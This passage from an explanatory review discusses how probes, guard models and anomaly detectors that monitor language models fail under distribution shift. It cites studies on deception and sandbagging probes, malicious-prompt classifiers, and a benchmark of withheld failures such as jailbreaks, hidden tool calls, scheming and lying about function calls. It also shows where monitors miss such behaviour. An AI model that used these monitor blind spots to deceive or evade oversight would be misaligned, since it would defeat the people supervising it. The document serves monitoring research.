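| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| (1, 50) | 2 | 0.88 | 50.0 |
| (5, 50) | 10 | 0.99995 | 50.2 |

The second point is nothing like the training data, but it gets the same score as the first because the second activation has a weight of zero. The third gets an even more confident score. A linear probe's confidence depends on how far a point lies from the boundary between the two classes, and a point far from the boundary can also be far from all the data. With 4,096 activations, a change along any of the 4,095 directions perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. Adding layers to the probe doesn't reliably help, since deep networks can also be confident far from their data.

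A probe should ignore most directions in activation space. A deception probe shouldn't classify text differently just because the conversation moves from cooking to taxes. It becomes unreliable when a new kind of text shifts the activations along the probe's direction w for a reason unrelated to deception, or when w no longer separates honest text from deceptive text.

The ignored directions can still help a separate detector. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split a classifier's activations into the part that contributes most to its output and the part that contributes least. When inputs were very unlike the training data, the part that contributes least distinguished them from familiar inputs better than the full activations did. For smaller shifts, the detection methods they tested worked better with only the part that contributes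 most, because the rest interfered.

A builder can therefore make the probe generalise, so that its verdicts stay correct on new inputs, or add a signal that shows when an input differs from the probe's training data. Most experiments measure generalisation, which reduces the number of errors but gives no warning of those that remain.

### From short prompts to long ones

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 3,175 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. Some test prompts were up to about a million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads), with the harmful request placed before, after or in the middle of ordinary code.

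These probes compute a value for every token and then combine the values into one score. The simplest method is to average them. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request gets a value of 10, every other token gets −1, and a positive score means an attack. In a 200-token prompt the average is 4.5. In a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.999, although the probe's values for the harmful tokens haven't changed.

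An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens, with each token's weight proportional to e^s, where s is its relevance (a softmax). If s is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts 148 times as much as an ordinary one. The short prompt now scores 9.9, but the long one still scores −0.8 because its ordinary tokens together outweigh the harmful ones by about 61 to one.

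Taking the maximum over tokens gives 10 at any length, but a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could produce a high value by chance. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, the probe flags 0.02% of harmless 200-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise probe for further tests. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The table below gives error rates for four of their probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it classifies the prompt directly.

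| Test prompts | Average | Attention | Maximum | Windows of ten | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Short, about coding | 1.05% | 0.3% | 1.88% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about cybersecurity | 11.41% | 10.07% | 17.45% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Several turns, about cybersecurity | 8.20% | 3.28% | 70.49% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
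| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.35% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 2.70% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 0.8% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.56% | 43.39% | 3.94% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe and the windowed probe differ by 5 percentage points on short attacks and by 96 on long ones. The paper attributes false alarms on long prompts to the softmax weighting, but its results show that the attention probe raised no false alarms on those prompts and missed most of the attacks, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

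A single overall score can hide such a failure. The paper's weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe missed almost nine in ten long attacks, but its weighted error was 3.53%, slightly lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model.

Training an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones cut its miss rate on the long ones to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Both results show better generalisation, but the windowed probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, and it gave each of those only a low score.

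### Passing middling scores to a language model

Running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model on the prompt again, so Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt passes if its probe score is below the lower threshold and counts as an attack if its score is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the prompts in between.

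When the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower weighted error than the windowed probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%), at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting. Even 3% would cost more than a fiftieth if those prompts were of average cost, so they were presumably shorter than most. The advantage over Flash alone is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap, and the researchers chose the best setting using the test results. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error, because Flash is sometimes wrong where the probe is right.

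The probe can fail loudly only when its score falls in the middle range, because only those scores trigger a second check. Suppose the two-activation probe from earlier has thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. The strange point (1, 50) goes to the language model, but so does the ordinary point (1, 0), because both score 0.88. The probe classifies (5, 50) as an attack without a further check. It gives (−5, 50) a probability of 0.00005, so the prompt passes.

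A cascade can therefore correct only the errors that the probe makes with middling scores. If a long prompt dilutes an attack until its score is well below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends the prompt to Flash, which missed only 6% of the long attacks, compared with 99% for the averaging probe. A builder could also send Flash a small random sample of the prompts that the probe confidently passes, much as the learner in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's work asks its mentor questions at random moments. A 1% sample would catch only about 1% of the attacks that the probe confidently misses, but it could show the operator that the probe had stopped working on long prompts.

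### When a probe recognises the dataset

Experimenters can name and test a shift in prompt length, but many other differences between collections of prompts are harder to list. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) therefore used leave-one-dataset-out testing to evaluate probes for malicious prompts on a benchmark of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. This method trains the probe on all the datasets but one, then tests it on the one left out. The usual method, cross-validation, mixes the datasets, so it tests the probe on new prompts from datasets also used in training.

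A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four language models, the AUROC was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points lower on the left-out datasets. *False Sense of Security* (2025) had already warned that near-perfect results on familiar data make these probes look better than they are.

One possible explanation is that the probes learned a shortcut. After merging two closely related datasets, Fomin had six datasets that contained only malicious prompts and five that contained only harmless ones. A probe can classify all of these prompts correctly by recognising their source, for example by learning that anything formatted like an office email is harmless. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy, or 96.6% after a sparse autoencoder converted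 the activations into a larger set of features, few of them active at once.

To find features that work as shortcuts, Fomin refitted the probe without each dataset in turn and compared each feature's new weight with its original one. For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 without the emails keeps only 15% of its original weight, so its usefulness depended on the emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the language model.

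The evidence suggests that the shortcuts don't cause the gap. David and Fomin (2026) point out in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the earlier analysis found these features don't causally account for it. The gap was 12.5 points even on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where recognising the source is much less useful. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes, adversarial training and removing the directions that identify datasets all failed to close it.

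David and Fomin had more success when they changed the input. They appended a short instruction to the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose score was already close to the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". They describe the gain as better ranking, not recalibration. The probe scores more malicious prompts above harmless ones, but its probability is not a better guide to whether it is right.

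A probe's AUROC can barely change while its recall at the threshold an operator uses falls sharply. When David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts in *Latent Undertow*, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The share of malicious prompts it missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%.

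### Design choices that matter only under shift

Some probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct. These uncertainty probes are meant to warn users of wrong answers, so when one fails silently, the user gets a wrong answer and false reassurance that it is correct.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 uncertainty probes in a test framework called ProbeDrift. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and made the examples progressively less like the test data. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on discarding answers one by one, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and tracking the quality of the answers that remain. A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

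| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer | No probe: the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

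The last column uses the probability that the language model gave to its own answer. This requires no labelled examples, so the choice of training data can't affect it. Of the 11 probe-based methods compared, only one beat it under shift, by 0.02 in one setting. With long answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the model's own probability was no better than chance.

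Stacey and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. The first four rows below are averages over two language models and three datasets, and the others are for Llama only.

| Design choice | Familiar data | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from a middle layer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Activations from the last layer | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Average over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
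| Last token of the answer only | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Short answers, labels from AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Short answers, labels from a language model | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Long answers, labels from AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Long answers, labels from a language model | −0.08 | 0.13 |

A builder who tested only on familiar data would see a difference of 0.01 between using the average and the last token, and might choose the last token because it is simpler. On a different task, the difference is 0.16. Ordinary test scores don't reveal such differences because, within one dataset, many directions in the activations can predict the label about equally well. The test doesn't show which of them the probe relies on, and their predictions diverge only when the data change.

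Averaging worked best here but worst for long prompts sent to Gemini, probably because signs that an answer is wrong may be spread over the whole answer, while a request for help with an attack can occupy a tiny part of a prompt. The number of layers in the probe mattered little in ProbeDrift, though purely linear probes were sometimes less robust.

In the rows on labels, AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, also did the grading. When a language model supplied both the training labels and the grades, probes for long answers appeared more robust. Part of the apparent failure to generalise may therefore be a difference between two graders' standards for a correct answer.

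The information a probe needs often survives the shift. Stacey and colleagues found that new linear probes trained on each dataset separately still worked, so the activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but in a different way. For the old probe, this is similar to concept shift, because the same score no longer has the same meaning.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input for uncertainty probes on seven datasets, covering short questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Four of them show how different the rankings can be (the figures are AUROCs):

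| What the probe reads | Same dataset | New dataset, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the model's own text | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Variation between layers, plus uncertainty about the next token | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Mahalanobis distance from correct answers | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |

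The third input does worse than the first two on familiar data but is clearly the best on a different task. It summarises how much the model's representation of an answer changes from layer to layer, without recording what the answer is about, which may be why it transfers. The first column averages over five language models and the other columns come from a single model, so small differences between columns mean little. With a second language model, the inputs ranked quite differently, though the raw activations again lost much of their advantage.

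Srey and colleagues also trained probes on the seven datasets together and applied them to individual factual claims in longer texts. The probes caught some invented facts, but they were close to chance on some subjects and made some errors with high confidence. Under shift, good ranking didn't always come with good calibration, so a probe that ranks answers well on a new task may still report misleading probabilities.

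### Restricting a probe to directions that transfer

If a probe relies on directions that predict the label only in its training data, removing them should help it work better on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In two of these, a simulated trader may lie about using inside information, either in its report or when asked to confirm that report. The third covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

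The experiments began with the first 100 principal components of the training activations. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. A probe restricted to a few components can't respond to anything outside them.

To find out whether a good selection of components existed, the researchers added them one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved results on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data. This search needed only 8 to 15 components on average, and on two of the datasets it came close to a probe trained on the new data. The search gives an upper limit for comparison, but builders can't use it under unmodeled change because they lack the labels it requires.

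For a method without such labels, a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two runs.

| Probe | AUROC, insider-trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
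| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's selection closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset and 25% on the second. On the third, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, so there was little left to gain. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, which suggests that this probe relied mainly on features specific to role-playing. The evidence covers one language model and one training dataset, and the result is weakest on sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data.

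This method improves generalisation but gives no warning when it fails. It also increases the number of directions in which the activations can change without affecting the score. These may include the directions that Zöngür and colleagues found most useful for recognising very unfamiliar inputs. A builder could compute the score from the selected components and use the full activations for a separate distance measure, but Yoo and Skapars didn't test that combination.

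### Relying less on a probe far from its data

The studies of deception probes and malicious-prompt probes measured only generalisation, as did the comparison of 19 inputs, although one of those inputs was a distance. Kramár and colleagues also measured what happens when a doubtful score triggers a second check. Only Stacey and colleagues used a measure of unfamiliarity to decide how much to rely on the probe.

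Their method, Hybrid Back-Off, combines the middle-layer probe with the language model's own probability for its answer. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a new answer's activations from the training data and finds R, the share of training examples that are closer to the centre. The weights are:

- for R up to 0.5, the model's own probability gets R + 0.5 and the probe gets the rest;
- for R above 0.5, the model's own probability gets all the weight.

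An answer more distant than 20% of the training examples thus gets 70% of its score from the model's own probability and 30% from the probe. The rule is very cautious. Even on familiar data, the probe has no influence on about half of all answers, because their R is above 0.5, and its average weight across all answers is only about 12.5%.

For short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than the probe (0.63) or the model's own probability (0.57) alone. It scored 0.61 with the mixture of other datasets and 0.57 in the three settings with larger shifts, where it in effect no longer used the probe. Distance was much less useful as an input to a learned probe. In ProbeDrift, the score of a probe trained on Mahalanobis distances fell from 0.30 on familiar data to −0.15 when the probe was trained on one other dataset with the same task, probably because the probe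 also has to learn how distance relates to correctness, and that relation can change too.

Hybrid Back-Off doesn't alert anyone, since the user still sees a single score. An operator could report R separately and raise an alarm when it is extreme, as Feng and colleagues did with the distance detectors they added to guard models, but ProbeDrift didn't measure how many wrong answers such an alarm would catch. The method also depends on its fallback, the model's own probability. With long answers, that probability was no better than chance, and the combination scored between −0.01 and 0.03 under shift. In such cases, it would be better to respond to a large distance by calling in a person than by switching to another score.

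## Experiments on monitors and anomaly detectors

Feng and colleagues added a distance measure to guard models as a second source of alarms. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), is unrelated to the materials-science benchmark of the same name.

### Seven withheld failures

Even if researchers found failures that were new to commercial guard models, developers would soon add them to the next model's training. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models, on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of failure:

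- **Jailbreaks:** an unusual prompt gets the assistant to help with something harmful, such as a request in a simple cipher for ways to sabotage an airliner's navigation system.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a function exists or that a failed call succeeded, as with the playlist.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly does something else, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger while checking whether 17 is prime.
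- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without arousing suspicion.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe.
- **Controlling behaviour:** the assistant subtly tries to direct what the user does.

In the last three sets, the prompts are familiar and only the response is new. In the others, the prompts are unusual too.

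The pretraining data of the underlying language models probably included descriptions of many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from its later training. They also used a language model to search the training data for each failure. It found few matches, most of which they attribute to the search model's mistakes. The highest share, 7.8%, was for controlling behaviour, which was also the withheld failure that the guard models caught most often. That failure may have been less new to the guard models than the others.

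Feng and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that each monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar, harmless conversations, or about 22.

### Adding novelty to suspicion

They tested two measures of novelty. One is perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activations, taken from its last layer at the end of the conversation. A weighted sum combines either measure with the guard model's score:

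S_combined = S_guard + λ · S_OOD.

The researchers put both measures on a common scale and averaged them. They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice didn't depend on any of the withheld failures.

This rule differs from raising an alarm whenever either score is high. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Alarm |
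|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | −4 | 55 | 1.5 | No |
| Familiar and harmful | 3 | 55 | 8.5 | Yes |
| New, and the guard model leans towards "safe" | −2 | 90 | 7 | Yes |
| New, and the guard model is sure it is safe | −6 | 90 | 3 | No |

In the last row, the guard model's confidence cancels the warning from the detector. Separate thresholds would prevent this, but each would have to be stricter to keep the total false positive rate at 1%.

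For guard models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open language model, recall was as follows:

| Failure | Guard model | Five guard models | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
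| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Published average** | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **Average without familiar harm** | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

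The published averages include familiar harm, so they overstate how well the monitors did on the withheld failures. The two detectors together raised the average for those failures by 7.9 percentage points, but the monitor still missed about 61% of them.

The ensemble takes the highest score from five guard models, so one high score is enough to raise an alarm. It didn't help here because the members' scores were highly correlated, much like those of the reward models from a single pretraining run that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of harmless conversations, so the threshold has to be higher too. With a guard model from another family, Qwen2.5, the ensemble did slightly better than a single model (33.5% against 32.0%), so its slightly worse result with Gemma may be due to chance.

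The benefit of the detectors depended heavily on the threshold. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a false positive rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. A monitor for rare failures has to operate at even lower false positive rates, where these experiments provide no evidence of a useful gain.

### Why the detectors missed lies about function calls

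None of the monitors in the table caught more than 3% of the missing-tool lies or of the insecure code. The perplexity detector missed nearly all of them because it averages over the whole conversation, which dilutes the few surprising tokens. In one test conversation, for example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments, but only a few tokens are surprising.

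Suppose most tokens have a perplexity of 4. If a mistaken function call takes up five tokens out of 400 and each has a perplexity of 40, the average is 4.45. If a flattering reply of the same length contains 60 tokens with a perplexity of 12, the average is 5.2. The flattering reply has a higher average, although none of its tokens is as surprising as those in the function call. Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they examined individual tokens, and perplexity helped more with sycophancy than Mahalanobis distance did.

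Mahalanobis distance is limited by what the guard model represents. When Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in a guard model's activations, familiar conversations fell roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell along the same line, so they didn't look new, and the detector added relatively little. The guard model's training hadn't required it to keep the distinctions that would set these responses apart. Li and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers.

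This can't be the whole explanation. The pretrained model, before guard training, should have kept more of those distinctions. But a detector using its activations raised average recall to only 39.4%, compared with 44.8% for one using the guard model's activations. A general language model's activations also vary with topic and style, which can hide the relevant differences.

The detector's relative gains were largest on function calls and insecure code, which lay well away from the line in the plot. But those gains started from almost nothing, and a rise from 0% to 1.8% is infinite in relative terms. The harmless Swahili conversations were distant enough that the detector overrode the guard model nearly every time. It measured a knock-knock joke in Swahili as more anomalous than a lie about a failed function call.

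### Larger guard models and broader training data

Instead of adding detectors, a developer could use a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times larger that had no detectors. The smaller model's advantage came mainly from scheming cases, where its recall with detectors was 43.3%, compared with 24.8% for the larger model. The smaller model caught 35.8% of those cases without detectors, so the detectors account for less than half of that difference.

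In the Gemma family, too, the smallest guard model with both detectors scored lower (34.8%) than the middle-sized one alone (38.8%). Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model raised its average only from 40.4% to 40.8%, while adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model with unsuitable settings.

To test whether broader training data would make the detectors unnecessary, they added some of the withheld failures to the training data and tested on the rest. Training on one failure helps with similar ones, so they compared two arrangements. In the first, six guard models each trained on one additional failure, and a conversation counted as detected if any of them flagged it. In the second, a single guard model trained on all six. If the single model did better, it had learned something more general from the variety itself.

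| Failure in the test | Original guard model | Any of six narrower models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

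More varied training data helped considerably with scheming and hidden tool calls, but hardly helped with other failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because six models with a false positive rate of 1% each can together flag up to 6% of harmless conversations. Even so, the model trained on all six other failures missed 98% of the insecure code. Broader data mostly helped with failures that resembled something in the data, and developers can't count on that resemblance under unmodeled change.

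### Making harmless novelty familiar

The harmless Swahili conversations show how many false alarms come with the detectors' extra recall. The table also includes a monitor that adds a language model's own estimate of how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
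| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity provided most of the benefit of Mahalanobis distance with about a ninth of the false alarms. Stated uncertainty produced even fewer false alarms, but it was unreliable because it lowered average recall with the smallest Qwen model.

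Feng and colleagues propose that developers review harmless anomalies and add them to the detector's training data. Adding twenty Swahili conversations removed over 90% of the false alarms without lowering average recall. But none of the seven failure sets was built from Swahili conversations, so the test could not show whether the detector had also started to miss harmful Swahili conversations.

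The formula for Mahalanobis distance suggests that adding a few safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data would also make harmful ones look less anomalous. Suppose the detector has 40,000 safe training conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about 1 + (20/40,000) × 100² = 6, which reduces their distance from 100 to about 100/√6, or 41. The calculation uses only activations, so the distance falls just as much for a harmful Swahili conversation in the same direction. The guard model would then have to detect it, despite having had practically no Swahili in its safety training.

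The playlist example shows the same danger more clearly. Suppose a reviewer finds a conversation in which a function call fails and the assistant honestly reports the failure. Because the conversation is harmless, the reviewer adds it and others like it to the detector's data. Failed calls then no longer look anomalous, so the detector loses its best signal for flagging an assistant that lies about one.

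*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) studies a monitor that draws the smallest possible box around the features of each class's training images and rejects anything outside it. A few odd images can stretch such a box a long way. When the researchers left out training images that the classifier got wrong (only 127 of 50,000 for one network), the monitor's average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The improvement was small but consistent across datasets, and it suggests that even occasional mistakes by a reviewer could weaken a detector.

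When an anomaly turns out to be harmless, developers can reduce the risk by collecting both harmless examples for the detector and harmful examples for the guard model. For instance, before training the detector to treat Swahili as normal, they could translate known harmful conversations into Swahili, check whether the guard model catches them, and train it on any it misses. This is harder for failed function calls, because developers have to anticipate the lie that might follow.

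### Counting the errors a monitor stops

Flagging nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations is an excellent result if a monitor is judged on recognising unfamiliar inputs, but it stopped no errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that, for safety, monitors should be judged on how well they stop wrong outputs. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct.

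They tested how much the two standards differ by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which flags every image from a new dataset and none from the familiar one. They paired it with two image classifiers on 27 new datasets. When the new images belonged to unknown classes, every alarm was justified because the classifier had no correct label to give. Yet the median recall for errors was below 0.93, since the detector missed the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. Recall was lower when the new images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and many of the alarms were for images the classifier had labeled correctly.

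The choice of standard also changed which monitor looked best. Of the six monitors Guérin and colleagues compared, the box method clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for new images.

Their standard requires the correct answer for every test case, which is easy to get for labelled photographs but takes much more work for long conversations. The standard also doesn't make a test more representative. A monitor that stops 95% of errors under blur and brightness changes may stop far fewer under a change that nobody thought to include.

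In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) measured how much detection results vary with the kind of change. Their benchmark, BROAD, tests image classifiers on five kinds: classes absent from training, attacks designed to cause errors, computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur or snow, and photographs that show two known objects at once. The AUROCs below are for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier.

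| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Two objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely class | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance, average of all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Combination of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

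Averaging the distance over all layers gave the best result in the table for attacks and corruptions. For photographs with two objects it did far worse than chance, so the detector usually scored these images as more ordinary than the familiar ones. A builder who tested only corruptions would have chosen the detector that failed worst on these ambiguous photographs.

The combination in the last row uses a mixture of bell curves to learn which sets of scores are normal for familiar images, so it can flag an unusual combination even when each score looks ordinary by itself. Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose scores that were not highly correlated, which may be why combining them worked better than Feng and colleagues' ensemble of similar guard models. With an older type of network, the best combination averaged 0.74, only slightly above the best single detector's 0.72.

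Guille-Escuret and colleagues also found that detectors good at recognising attacked or corrupted images tended to be good at recognising the errors these images caused. Novelty tests can therefore help a builder choose between detectors for some kinds of change, but they don't measure how many errors the chosen detector will miss.

### Looking for unusual reasoning inside the model

All these detectors look for unusual inputs or outputs, or for activations that reflect them. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, instead looks for signs that a model produced its answer in an unusual way. Two answers may be equally convincing to a supervisor even though one came from sound reasoning and the other from a trick that happens to please supervisors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the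 proposal as not requiring anyone to understand all of the model's reasoning or guess what triggers the trick. A detector learns what the model's internal features look like on trusted examples, then flags departures for people to investigate or discard.

Johnston and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, tested this on models they had deliberately made "quirky". They fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on simple questions labelled with a character's name. If the name was Alice or one of 15 similar names, they trained the model to give the true answer. If it was Bob or one of 15 others, the model learned to use a faulty rule of thumb, which sometimes gave the right answer anyway.

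The detectors learned from trusted examples drawn from the easiest quarter of the questions, using only four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with new names of both kinds. A good detector should accept harder questions and new names but flag when the model switches to the faulty rule. An earlier version of the data had only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Adding names made detection harder or left it unchanged on every task but one.

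The researchers tried many internal features, including raw activations and estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the answer. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the detectors. An asterisk marks cases where the model had not properly learned the quirk, so there was little or no unusual reasoning to find.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
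|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic and poorly for most other tasks with Llama. Some of the low scores can be explained by Llama not having learned the quirk, but it did learn the quirk for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than guessing on those tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks. A builder with a new kind of task could not tell from these results whether to expect a score of 0.97 or 0.49.

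Johnston and colleagues included two tasks with an accidental shift that made detection harder. Almost all the easy science questions had the answer "true", and almost all the hard ones "false". The population questions had a similar imbalance. A detector trained on the easy questions could therefore flag an ordinary "false" answer as unusual.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. Mistral had barely learned the quirk for modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.88. They must have been responding to something other than a change in how the model answered, perhaps the names themselves. Detection was also about as good when the faulty rule gave the right answer as when it didn't. The detectors may have been responding to faulty reasoning behind correct answers, as Christiano's proposal requires, but they may equally have been responding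 to Bob-like names.

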